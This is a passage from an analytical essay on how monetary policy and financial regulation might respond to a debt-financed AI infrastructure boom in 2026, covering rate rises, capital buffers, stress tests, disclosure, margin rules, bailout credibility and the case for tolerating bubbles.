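White thinks that opponents who doubt the power of higher rates make their case too easy by focusing on asset prices. They ask which price the central bank should control, how it would know the right level, and how large a rate rise it would take to stop investors who expect big gains. White treats asset prices as one symptom of easy credit among several, including falling lending standards, low household saving and excessive investment. A central bank that aims to slow the growth of debt has to discourage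 borrowers and lenders, which doesn't require it to decide what any share is worth or to deter a speculator who hopes for 20% a year. Borrowers and lenders usually have much thinner margins. A fund that borrows at 6% to lend at 8% loses a quarter of its margin if its own borrowing costs rise by half a point and it cannot pass the increase on.

White also argues that inflation will not necessarily rise in time to warn of a dangerous boom. He cites the slumps that began in 1825, 1873 and 1929 and the later crises in the Nordic countries, Japan and South East Asia. Each followed a credit boom, and none followed a marked acceleration of inflation, so a central bank watching only inflation could have missed the danger in all six cases. But the list includes only booms that ended badly, so it cannot show how often credit booms end in a crisis.

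White's second claim rests on the Fed's record. The Fed cut rates after the stock market crash of 1987, during the property slump of 1990–91, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed in 1998, after technology shares collapsed in 2001, and at the start of the financial crisis in 2007. Over the same period, its officials repeatedly said they would not raise rates to restrain a boom as such. White calls this policy "highly asymmetrical".

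Such a record can change what investors do beforehand. Suppose a $100 investment is equally likely to gain $30 or lose $40. On average it loses $5, so a sensible fund declines it. If the fund expects the central bank to respond to any general fall with rate cuts that halve the loss, it now expects to gain $30 or lose $20, an average gain of $5. The fund buys, probably with borrowed money, although the investment is no better than before. This is moral hazard, and traders called the supposed guarantee the "Greenspan put", after the put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell at a fixed price.

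It also means that each rescue may have to be bigger than the last, because there is more debt to support. White compares the process to a steam-driven saw whose governor corrects the engine's speed too strongly. Each correction overshoots and requires a larger one, until the machine shakes itself apart. Engineers respond by letting the speed vary a little. White suggests that a central bank that tolerates small recessions may likewise avoid bigger ones. A bank that does not tolerate them will eventually run out of room to cut rates, since it cannot take them far below zero.

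American interest rates fitted this account for thirty years. The Fed's main rate peaked at about 9.8% in 1989, 6.5% in 2000, 5.25% in 2007 and 2.5% in 2019, and each peak came before a round of cuts. But inflation also fell over most of that period, which would have lowered rates even without rescues. The Fed then raised its rate to about 5.5% after prices surged in 2021 and 2022, so the decline could be reversed. The record is consistent with White's claim but does not prove it, and nobody can observe what would have happened to jobs and banks if the Fed had refused to cut in 2001 or 2007.

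White's tolerance of small recessions is the hardest part of his case to accept. A deliberate slowdown is certain to harm the people who lose their jobs, while the crisis it may prevent is uncertain and might have hurt different people. White wants regulators and central banks to resist credit booms together, rather than relying on interest rates alone.

High inflation affects the moral hazard argument in 2026 because investors have less reason to count on a rescue when the central bank is raising rates and might be unable to reverse course. But the economy may then need a rescue that the central bank can't provide, as Wadhwani warned in June 2008, when oil was expensive and credit was drying up. He added that even if a central bank can cut rates, damaged banks may not pass the cuts on to borrowers. Anyone who fears that outcome has a reason to want a smaller boom.

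### Lenders whom regulators cannot reach

Mishkin and Bernanke both preferred regulation as the first defence. Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist who was then a governor of the Fed, explained in a February 2013 speech on overheated credit markets why regulation might not be enough. Supervisors can restrict only the institutions they supervise, so if they stop a bank from making a risky loan, someone else may make it. But commercial banks, offshore hedge funds and special-purpose companies, which exist only to hold certain assets and debts, all face the same market interest rates. Stein conceded that monetary policy might not be quite the right tool, but said that its advantage was that "it gets in all of the cracks".

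AI companies can raise money from many sources outside the banking system. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, puts private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related firms at $200 billion in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2016. Over the same period, AI's share of all private credit lending rose from less than 2% to 8%. Bank capital rules affect these funds only indirectly. The venture that owns Meta's Louisiana campus is not a lender. A bank regulator could limit what banks lend to such a company, but could not stop an insurer or a bond fund from financing it.

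Even insiders find it hard to tell where the borrowing is. In May, an advisory panel to the New York Fed (2026) discussed where the leverage in AI finance is and raised questions about the transparency of private credit. However, members saw no sign of the complex layers of repackaged loans that preceded earlier crises, and thought the repackaging of AI debt was still at an early stage.

An interest rate rise would affect these borrowers in different ways. Most private credit loans have a floating rate, which means that the interest follows short-term market rates. The $100 million data centre in the earlier example earns $10 million a year and carries an $80 million loan. At a floating rate of 8%, interest costs $6.4 million a year, which leaves $3.6 million for everything else, including repayment. If the Fed raises rates by one percentage point, interest rises to $7.2 million and the remainder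 falls by more than a fifth. The owner may still be able to pay, but both owner and lender will be more cautious about a loan for a second building.

Rate rises have less effect on projects already financed at a fixed rate. The investors in the Louisiana campus will receive 6.58% a year however high the Fed raises rates. To influence such investors, the Fed would have to act before they lend, because afterwards a higher rate mostly reduces the resale value of their bonds. The case for raising rates therefore depends on doing it early, but by late 2026 developers and technology groups had already borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars.

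Stein's point does not establish that the lenders a central bank can reach will change their behaviour. *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, thinks AI demand is "largely beyond the Fed's reach". Donovan says that to offset it, the Fed would have to bring the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates close to recession. Higher rates also affect people who are not speculating on AI. *Fed minutes* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that American mortgage rates have passed 7% in recent months and home sales have withered.

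Among AI borrowers, higher interest rates would most affect start-up cloud companies and developers with thin margins and floating-rate debt. These borrowers are also the most likely to default, so advocates can fairly say that higher rates would restrain borrowing where restraint is most useful. Higher rates would have the least effect on the few companies that pay for most of the construction.

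### What the Fed did in 2026

The Fed raised rates in September 2026 for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Its staff estimated that consumer prices had risen by 3.8% in the year to August, against a target of 2%, and by 3.4% excluding energy and many foods. They attributed the increase in inflation over the year mostly to tariffs, geopolitical conflict that had pushed up energy and other costs, and higher prices for consumer technology. They linked the higher technology prices to AI, because data centres compete with makers of phones and computers for chips and components.

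The AI boom was also contributing a little to the higher interest rates that other borrowers faced. Yields on two- to ten-year US government debt rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings. Market commentators gave several reasons, including competition for funds from companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure.

On 28 October the committee voted ten to two to leave the rate unchanged (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). The dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted a rise. Warsh said that financial conditions had tightened since September but that he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

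The Fed published the minutes of that meeting on 18 November, as *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026*. They do not name speakers but indicate how many officials held each view, with words such as "most" and "a few". On inflation, many officials said that AI construction was straining supplies and raising the price of consumer technology, and several saw the pressure spreading to other industries. Li (2026), in *美联储纪要鹰声大作*, an account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the passage on financial stability:

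- Almost all officials discussed the risks if returns on AI investment disappointed investors.
- Many explored what might follow a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets.
- Most noted that AI debt had grown fast, and that much of it came through complex and opaque arrangements.
- A few remarked that exposure was becoming concentrated in a handful of companies.

Fed staff added that leases kept off balance sheets and circular financing could magnify losses. At the January meeting, only a few officials said that AI finance in opaque private markets needed monitoring, according to minutes reproduced by the research firm TrendMacro (2026). By October, most officials were commenting on this opacity.

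Warsh spoke about the same danger on 16 November at a Fed conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco. After heavy investment and large gains in share prices, he said, "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall". He thought this could slow the economy and lead to a more notable rise in unemployment, and said that Fed staff had begun to study scenarios for AI's effects. Rugaber points out that Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centres for some of it. Warsh also did not propose raising rates to make such a fall less severe.

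The committee next meets on 8 and 9 December 2026. In mid-November traders put the chance of a quarter-point rise at about 95%. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, wanted officials to consider a half-point rise, arguing that inflation was spreading to more goods and services. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, saw no need for "dramatic action". Their disagreement, like the rest of the public debate about December, was about how fast to bring inflation down.

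### Why the rate rises are not leaning

A central bank leans against a boom when it sets rates higher than inflation and employment require. In October almost all officials thought further rises would probably be appropriate, and they gave returning inflation to 2% as the reason. AI was a factor in the decision to wait because many officials wanted to see whether AI investment would keep up its pace, but they wanted this information to forecast inflation. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the July minutes had already presented AI's effect on inflation and its threat to financial stability as separate risks.

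A rough calculation suggests that rates in the autumn of 2026 were, if anything, lower than inflation alone required. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule of thumb that many central banks still use as a yardstick:

interest rate = inflation + normal real rate + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The normal real rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Suppose it is 1% and the output gap is zero. Inflation excluding food and energy was 3.2% in August under the government's new method, so the rule gives 3.2 + 1 + 0.6 + 0, or 4.8%. The Fed's actual rate was about 3.9%. Some officials would subtract some of this to account for tariffs, whose effect on inflation should fade. Even so, it is hard to argue that 3.9% includes an extra margin against the AI boom.

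The rise still restrains the boom, because lenders pass on a higher rate whatever the Fed's motive, and a developer who cancels a data centre at 3.9% would do so either way. The motive affects how long rates stay high. A central bank fighting inflation stops when inflation is back under control, while one leaning against a boom continues for as long as debt and asset prices look excessive. Most officials in October expected AI's pressure on prices to ease eventually. If it does and borrowing continues to grow, the ordinary policy will be to lower rates, but advocates of leaning will want to keep them up.

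Officials may find it hard to tell which of the two they are doing. In their July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues explain that AI affects both demand and supply. Building data centres adds to demand immediately, and rising AI shares encourage their owners to spend. If AI raises productivity, it also adds to what the economy can supply, but later and by an uncertain amount. The median of the estimates they collect is an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth. They expect AI to raise inflation before lowering it.

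Strong growth could therefore mean that the economy is overheating or that its capacity has grown. The job market is just as hard to interpret. Unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in the countries best prepared for AI, but stayed flat in the least prepared. Lower rates would help if companies are merely being cautious about hiring, but would mostly raise prices if AI is replacing workers whose skills do not fit the new jobs.

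These uncertainties affect whether a given interest rate counts as leaning against the boom. If AI has already raised the economy's capacity so much that output is 2% below what it could sustain, the rule in the calculation above gives 3.8%, and the Fed's actual rate is about right. If AI has instead left capacity unchanged and made companies so eager to invest that the normal real rate is 1.5%, the rule gives 5.3%, and the Fed is stimulating the boom. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that faster productivity growth could raise companies' demand for funds and with it the level of interest rates, even if inflation declines.

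Aldasoro and his co-authors conclude that central banks could err in either direction, and recommend moving gradually as data arrive. This advice is harder to follow for someone who fears a debt boom, since borrowing continues while the central bank waits. But the uncertainty behind it also weakens any confident call for raising rates against the boom in late 2026. If officials cannot estimate the rate that inflation and employment require to within a point and a half, they cannot know whether an extra quarter or half point would go beyond ordinary policy to restrain the boom or is already part of what ordinary policy requires.

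## The case for targeted rules on AI finance

Advocates of targeted measures would leave share prices and the general interest rate alone, so officials would not have to judge what an AI company is worth or which interest rate counts as leaning against a bubble. Officials would instead have to find out who has borrowed, against what, and who loses if the expected income doesn't arrive. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in November that "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science", as EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports. A regulator who accepts that can still check whether a lender would survive a large loss on AI.

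*Bridging Between Policymakers' and Economists' Views on Bubbles* (2018), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes how the debate shifted after 2008 from leaning versus cleaning up to "lean versus screen". Screening means using supervision and regulation to keep credit away from overheated assets. It rests on Mishkin's premise that credit-driven bubbles do the most harm. A limit on lending can slow a credit-fed boom without raising the cost of a mortgage, but it does nothing if investors are using their own money. AI partly fits the premise. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that outside investors would supply about half, mostly as debt.

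### Extra bank capital in booms

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up in good times and may use in bad ones. Regulators set it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. An ordinary company loan usually counts in full, while a safe government bond may count as zero.

A bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and an 11% capital requirement must hold $110 billion of capital. A one-point buffer raises that to $120 billion. If AI firms default on 40% of the bank's $50 billion of data-centre loans and the bank recovers half of what they owe, it loses $10 billion, the whole buffer. The regulator then releases the buffer, and the bank can keep lending with its remaining $110 billion. If the bank had started with only $110 billion, the same loss would have left it with $100 billion, enough to support about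 $909 billion of risk-weighted assets. It would have had to raise capital in the middle of a crash or shed roughly $90 billion of loans, many of them to customers with no connection to AI.

The buffer protects banks much better than it slows a boom. If shareholders expect a 10% return and the bank could otherwise have borrowed the money at 4%, an extra percentage point of capital adds about 0.06 percentage points to the cost of a loan, which would lead few developers to cancel a data centre.

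American regulators can set the countercyclical capital buffer at up to 2.5% for the largest banks, but they have never raised it above zero. In the euro area, national authorities set it, and the ECB can add to it. Under international rules, the rate depends on where the borrower is. A British bank that lends to a data centre in Louisiana therefore generally applies the American rate of zero, even though Britain's own rate is 2%. Lithuania and Croatia will each raise their buffers by a quarter of a percentage point in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026), but those increases apply to lending in those two countries.

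The larger gap is lending that bypasses banks. In the earlier example, the owner of a $100 million data centre borrowed $80 million, and the centre's value then fell to $67 million. A bank could have made that loan itself, lent $50 million to a private credit fund that made the loan, or had no part in it. If a bank lends to a fund whose investors take the first losses, the bank's loan can count at as little as 20% of its value in calculating how much capital the bank needs.

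| | Bank makes the loan | Fund makes the loan, partly with bank credit | Fund makes the loan with its investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lends | $80 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Risk-weighted assets | $80 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Capital that a one-point buffer adds | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | Nothing |
| Who loses the $13 million | Bank | Fund's investors | Fund's investors |

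In the last column, a regulator could double or triple the buffer and the fund would still make the loan on the same terms. If the site lost value, the fund's investors would bear the loss, with no bank capital to absorb any of it. Some people consider that a good result, since the investors chose the risk and the fund holds no deposits. It is more worrying if the investors are life insurers, or if the fund has to sell other assets to repay investors who want their money back.

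Euro area banks show the same pattern. By June 2026 they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain, about €11 billion of which had not yet been drawn. The total excludes some lending booked outside the euro area. In its November review, the ECB judged that a fall in AI asset prices would do banks little direct harm but could affect them through their close links with non-banks.

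### Limits on one borrower or one sector

International standards generally bar a bank from lending more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital, its highest-quality capital, to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. The United States, the EU and Britain all apply versions of this limit to their large banks. The limit is meant to keep one borrower's failure from sinking the bank. A bank with $150 billion of Tier 1 capital could lend up to $37.5 billion to one cloud company.

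The difficulty is deciding who counts as one borrower. Ten data centres may have ten separate owners but a single tenant, so all ten loans go bad if that tenant stops paying. The rules tell banks to look for such dependence, for instance when one company gets half its revenue from another. But they require the check only when a loan exceeds 5% of capital, which is $7.5 billion for this bank. It could lend $7 billion to each of the ten owners, $70 billion in all, without having to run the check. Supervisors could close much of this gap by grouping loans by the tenant whose rent repays them.

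No international rule limits how much a bank can lend to a whole industry. American regulators came close in 2006, when they told banks to expect closer scrutiny if their construction loans exceeded their capital or their commercial property loans exceeded three times their capital. Similar guidance could cover loans that depend on AI revenue. Regulators would first have to define such loans, and a loan to an electricity company building a power station for a data centre would be hard to classify. The 2006 guidance came late in a property boom and did not force banks to lend less, so many small banks entered the 2008 crisis with heavy property lending.

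### Stress tests with an AI crash

In a stress test, a regulator describes a hypothetical crisis and estimates what it would cost each bank. An AI scenario could assume that technology shares halve in price, several start-ups that rent computing power fail, the resale price of chips collapses and AI firms rush to draw on their credit lines. Combining these losses is useful because a bank may have lent to a chipmaker, to that chipmaker's customer and to a hedge fund that owns shares in both, with different staff monitoring each loan.

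Stress test results help set capital requirements for the largest American banks, so adding an AI crash to the tests could make those banks hold more capital against one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that at the end of September the Fed voted six to one to average the results over two years and to invite comments on its scenarios and models every year. Averaging would weaken the effect of a new scenario. If a bank lost three points of capital in one year's test and five in the next because the Fed had added an AI crash, its requirement would reflect a loss of four. Outsiders could use the comment process to propose an AI scenario, and banks could use it to argue against one.

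American banks all passed the Federal Reserve's stress tests again in June. Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, asked whether the tests are severe enough. The results are reassuring only if the test scenario resembles the next crisis, and the tests don't cover private credit funds or insurers.

The Bank of England has gone further by testing Britain's private markets, including the funds that operate in them. In October it was also considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). It has since announced a different "frontier AI" test for 2027. That test concerns cyber incidents and service interruptions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), so it will not show who would lose money if AI assets fell in price.

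### Disclosure of leases and guarantees

Disclosure rules aim to let lenders and shareholders see promises that a company does not record as debt. These investors can then charge risky companies more for funding, without an official having to set a limit. Companies already report leases that they have signed but that have not begun, so the Fed and Cape Fear Advisors were able to add them up. But the figures are scattered through the notes to the accounts, are usually undiscounted, and seldom show which promises overlap.

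American companies used to have to disclose more. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with debts hidden in separate entities, Congress ordered clearer reporting of off-balance-sheet arrangements. From 2003, the SEC required a table of debts, leases and purchase commitments, arranged by due date. It dropped the table in 2020 because it thought most of the information was available elsewhere in companies' filings. The SEC could restore it and add three items that matter for AI: the present value of the payments, the events that would trigger each guarantee, and the names of the largest customers and tenants on whom the company's promises depend.

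The Financial Accounting Standards Board could go further and make tenants record a lease when they sign it, which would bring the big technology companies' leases that have not yet started onto their balance sheets. Companies can reasonably object that a tenant owes no rent on a building that does not exist yet, and that the developer may never finish it. Fuller notes to the financial statements would give investors most of the same information without that problem.

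The SEC's disclosure rules mainly apply to companies that sell securities to the public. A developer that borrows from one private fund can keep its accounts private, and so can the fund. Disclosure also changes nothing if investors read it and remain optimistic. Its main advantage is that it costs little if the boom turns out to be sound. Lenders may even charge a company less if they can see that it is able to meet its commitments.

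### Insurers and private credit funds

American states limit risk at life insurers through capital charges and caps on single holdings. The charge on a bond depends mainly on its credit rating. An insurer that buys $1 billion of bonds rated A+, like those that financed Meta's Louisiana campus, needs less than $10 million of capital against them. The model law that many states draw on also caps holdings from one issuer at 3% of the insurer's assets.

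Both rules have the same weakness as the limits on banks. The venture that owns the Louisiana campus is a separate issuer from Meta, so an insurer could hold both companies' bonds and count them separately. State regulators could count them together, or raise the capital charge on bonds whose repayment depends on one tenant renewing a lease. Insurers could respond by transferring assets and the matching obligations to reinsurers, which insure insurers, in places with different capital rules, such as Bermuda.

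Slok, the Apollo economist, argues against such limits, citing research that found insurers to be "safe hands" that steady asset prices in downturns because they seldom have to sell quickly. If regulators push them out, data centres may end up with lenders less able to hold on through a downturn. This is a good reason to let insurers hold long leases with strong tenants. But being able to wait does not help once a tenant has left and the chips are obsolete, so the argument does little to justify leaving the charge unchanged on every A+ data-centre bond.

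Since April 2026, EU rules have capped borrowing by private credit funds. A fund may hold assets worth up to 1.75 times its investors' money if they can withdraw it, and up to three times if the money is locked in. The United States has no general cap for private funds, although the law limits listed lending companies to about two dollars of debt for each dollar of shareholders' money. The EU cap does not apply when a fund run by an American firm for American investors lends to an American data centre.

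Vujčić of the ECB told a conference in Frankfurt on 16 November that investment funds should match their withdrawal terms to how quickly they can sell their assets. He feared that a sudden change of mind about AI would set off withdrawals and forced sales, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). Longer notice periods would help with that, but they would not stop a fund from making a bad loan or reduce the loss on one. Vujčić conceded in the same speech that the tools for dealing with systemic risk outside banks remain limited (Colliander, *ECB varnar*, Realtid, 2026).

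### Margin rules for leveraged investors

The rules above deal with companies that borrow to build, but investors also borrow to buy AI shares and bonds. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund told central bankers at the ECB's annual forum that "there’s leverage by the borrowers and there’s leverage by the investors", according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*.

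Margin is the part of the price that an investor must pay with its own money. Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 million of AI shares with a margin of 20%, borrows the other $80 million and must keep the margin at 20%. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $90 million and the fund's stake falls to $10 million. To restore the margin, it must sell $40 million of shares into a falling market, which cuts its holding to $50 million. With a margin of 50%, the fund would have borrowed $50 million. The same fall would leave it with a stake of $40 million, and it would need to sell only $10 million of shares.

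Such sales are already visible. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) reports that investors had substantially increased their use of leverage in equity markets since December 2025. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's judgment that hedge funds made recent falls worse by reducing their borrowing, though other markets suffered little. The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could also make global investors sell government bonds.

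The Fed has had the power to set margin requirements for buying shares since 1934. It changed the requirement more than twenty times over the next forty years and has left it at 50% since 1974. Large investors can get around it with arrangements such as total return swaps, in which a bank buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to a fund for a fee. The fund takes the risk without borrowing to buy shares. Archegos, an American family investment firm, built up enormous positions this way, and its banks lost more than $10 billion when it collapsed in 2021.

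Vujčić wants authorities to consider leverage limits for hedge funds and minimum margins for loans secured on bonds and shares. If only one country adopts them, funds will borrow elsewhere. A sudden rise in margins on existing positions would force the sales that the minimums are meant to prevent, so regulators would do better to apply them to new positions and phase them in while prices are steady.

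### Refusing a rescue in advance

Moral hazard weakens all of these rules, so what governments say and do about rescues before a crash is part of their policy on the boom.

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps government would help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop". A government guarantee would have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply and put up less of its own money. Within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused the point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, wrote on X: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that America had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would replace it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,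 agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions, but said OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories, rather than for its own data centres.

Sacks's argument works when a company fails through its own mistakes, but it is much weaker in a general crash, when the rivals who are supposed to take over are also losing customers and funding.

Governments would also find it hard to keep a promise not to rescue failing AI firms. Suppose that the failure of an AI developer, along with its landlords and lenders, would cost the economy $300 billion, and that a rescue would cost taxpayers $50 billion. Before a crash, the best policy is to promise no rescue, because the promise makes lenders careful. But once the crash comes, a government that compares the two figures will pay for the rescue. Lenders can foresee this, so they discount the promise. In September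 2008, the American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on a Monday and agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG the next day.

Governments can therefore credibly refuse a bailout only if they reduce the cost of failure in advance. In the example, that cost would have to fall from $300 billion to less than $50 billion. Ensuring that lenders have enough capital to absorb the loss would help most. Governments could also require plans for keeping a bankrupt developer's data centres running under a new owner, and could avoid depending on a single AI company for defence or public services.

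The law can help a government refuse bailouts, but only within limits. Since 2010 it has barred the Fed from using its emergency powers to lend to a single failing company, and has required the Treasury's approval for any emergency programme. Programmes open to many borrowers remain legal, such as the one the Fed announced in March 2020 to buy the bonds of creditworthy companies. AI borrowers have issued a large share of such bonds in 2026, so a similar programme in a crash would support them even if it didn't single them out. A government that doesn't want to rescue them could announce now what it would charge them for support, or that it would exclude bonds issued by data-centre ventures.

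### Subsidies that push the other way

Financial regulators worry about AI debt, but tax law encourages it. A US law of July 2025 made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year they buy it. A profitable company that buys $100 million of chips and pays tax at 21% saves $21 million at once. If it had to deduct the cost in five equal yearly parts, the saving would be worth about $18.1 million today at a discount rate of 8%, so the rule is worth about $2.9 million to the company. An extra percentage point of interest on an $80 million loan costs $0.8 million a year, so the tax break would cover more than three years of that extra interest.

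The same law raised the limit on how much interest companies can deduct, which favours borrowing over raising money from shareholders and helps capital-heavy businesses most. Most states have also exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax. Louisiana did so in 2024, the year Meta announced its campus there. In November 2025 the federal government lent $1 billion towards reopening a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

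These measures have defenders. Immediate deduction applies to a bakery's ovens as well as to chips, and many economists think that deferring tax on investment is good policy at any time. Officials who see AI as a contest with China want more data centres than the market would build alone. But ending a tax preference for debt should be the first step against excessive borrowing, since it requires no forecast of AI's profits and reaches companies that no bank regulator supervises. Central banks can only recommend this change, which Congress and the state legislatures would have to make.

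### Loosening bank rules during the boom

Fed Governor Barr opposes the current deregulation of American banks. In a speech at American University, summarised in Lofchie's *FRB Governor Decries Bank Deregulation and Weakened Supervision*, he called it the most significant since the 2008 crisis. The agencies had made stress tests easier, weakened the leverage ratio (a minimum of capital against all assets, whatever their risk), cut the surcharge for the largest banks and proposed rules that fall short of the international standard. Barr put the total cut in the largest banks' required capital at 6%, or about $60 billion, which equals the one-point buffers of six banks like the one in the worked example.

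Barr also said that supervisors had become more lenient. The number of formal problems they tell the largest banks to fix had fallen to about half its 2024 level, and the share of large banks rated as well managed had doubled, which Barr called "grade inflation". Lofchie, a commentator on financial regulation, replies that Barr favours more regulation so consistently that it is hard to know how much weight to give his criticism.

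Supporters of the changes have a serious argument. If strict capital rules drive loans from banks to private credit funds, they move risk to places where supervisors see less of it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has long argued that excessive requirements push business out of banks. Supporters add that stress-test results used to jump from year to year, so banks held spare capital in case of a bad result, and averaging the results reduces that waste. They also say that a strict leverage ratio discourages banks from trading government bonds, because it treats a Treasury bond and a loan to a start-up as equally risky. Banks that trade more of those bonds could steady the market in a panic.

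Barr answers that regulators should tighten the rules on unsafe practices at non-banks instead of loosening the rules for banks. Banks had also committed more than $2.6 trillion of credit to non-banks in the second half of 2025. A bank with freer capital can therefore lend to a private credit fund instead of competing with it, and that loan needs little capital, as the table above shows. The case for loosening would be stronger if the relief applied only to loans that banks make and keep. Even if requirements had become too high, the timing of the relief is a further objection, because regulators can release capital in a crash only if banks built it up beforehand.

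Britain is also reducing requirements. On 26 November the Bank of England announced a consultation on lower capital requirements for major banks' domestic lending, in the same report in which it warned about AI debt. Its Financial Policy Committee had already cut its benchmark for Tier 1 capital from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets in December 2025, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The proposed relief conflicts less with the warning than it appears to, because it covers loans inside Britain and most AI borrowers are abroad. The committee also kept the countercyclical buffer at 2% and warned that "Reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability." But it did not raise the buffer in September, when it judged that linked risks had become more likely to occur together.

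The ECB advises national authorities to keep existing bank buffers in place. Its November review found that current requirements were not holding back bank lending, and that releasing the buffers in a crisis would help banks admit losses without cutting off lending to households and firms. The ECB sees greater weakness among non-banks, but its proposals on fund withdrawals and hedge fund borrowing have not been adopted.

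Bailey's November speech offers one reason why the tools lag behind the warnings. He argued that decisions on financial stability face louder lobbying and more sharply defined interests than decisions on interest rates. A quarter-point rate rise spreads its cost over millions of borrowers, few of whom would lobby against it, while a rule on loans secured by chips would fall on a few dozen firms that know how much it would cost them.

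## The case for letting the boom run

Higher interest rates and tighter lending rules would reduce investment in AI. Defenders of the boom think that would be a loss even if share prices are too high, because the data centres, power lines and discoveries would remain after a crash, and the public may gain more from them than shareholders lose.

Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, took this view in October 2025. In Axios' *SF Fed's Mary Daly says AI bubble not immediate risk* (2025), Daly describes AI as "more like a good bubble". Even if early investors earn less than they expect, she said, "It leaves us with something productive." She also saw little threat to the financial system, because big, stable companies with strong balance sheets were paying for the boom. Debt has since funded a much larger share of the boom.

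### Bubbles that leave something behind

The economic historian Carlota Perez gave the best-known version of this idea in her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. Each began with a few decades in which investors put money into the new industries, usually too much. A crash followed, and then a longer period in which people in the rest of the economy learned to use what the speculators had funded.

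Perez, the leading theorist of useful bubbles, does not recommend leaving this one alone. Her *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) places AI inside the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, much as plastics arrived midway through the age of mass production. In her account, governments stand back during a revolution's early decades while finance pays for experiments, then bring in new institutions and regulations once the technology's potential is clear. If AI belongs to a revolution that is fifty years old, the time for standing back has passed. Perez compares today's capital markets to a "global casino" and wants governments to push finance towards productive investment. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) quotes her: "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash". She also feared that the end of an AI bubble could set off "gigantic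 instability".

In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, the economist and veteran technology investor William Janeway argues that nobody can calculate the return on a canal or the internet before people have found uses for it. An economy run strictly for efficiency will not build such things, so getting them means tolerating waste. He expects the state to pay for basic research. He also expects it to keep the economy going when the bubble bursts, as do those who would clean up afterwards.

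Janeway (2025), in *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, judges a bubble by whether its assets could make the economy more productive and whether speculators are buying with borrowed money. The American housing bubble of 2004–07 failed both tests. Technology shares in the late 1990s mostly passed, and the damage after 2000 was modest. AI passes the first test more easily than the second. Janeway already saw signs of leverage in November 2025, citing a debt package of about $38 billion at the software company Oracle.

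Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue in *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* (2024) that some bubbles help people coordinate, according to extracts in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. In these bubbles investors bet that the future will be very different, whereas in the subprime mortgage bubble they bet on small gains from more of the same. In the 1990s, internet providers made online shops worth opening. The shops bought advertising, the advertising paid for free websites, and the websites gave more people a reason to go online. Each business was less risky because the others were investing at the same time. An AI boom may similarly help power companies, chip designers and software firms coordinate, although businesses that depend on one another's investment can also fail together.

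The argument in the book *Boom* depends partly on a loose definition of "bubble". Bayesian Investor's review, *Boom* (2024), finds the book's claim somewhat true, but partly because Hobart and Huber redefine the word. Their cases include the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme (Stripe Press, *Boom*), neither of which had a share price. These cases are evidence that concentrated spending can produce breakthroughs, but not that overpriced shares are a good way to raise the money.

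### Why investors spend too little on invention

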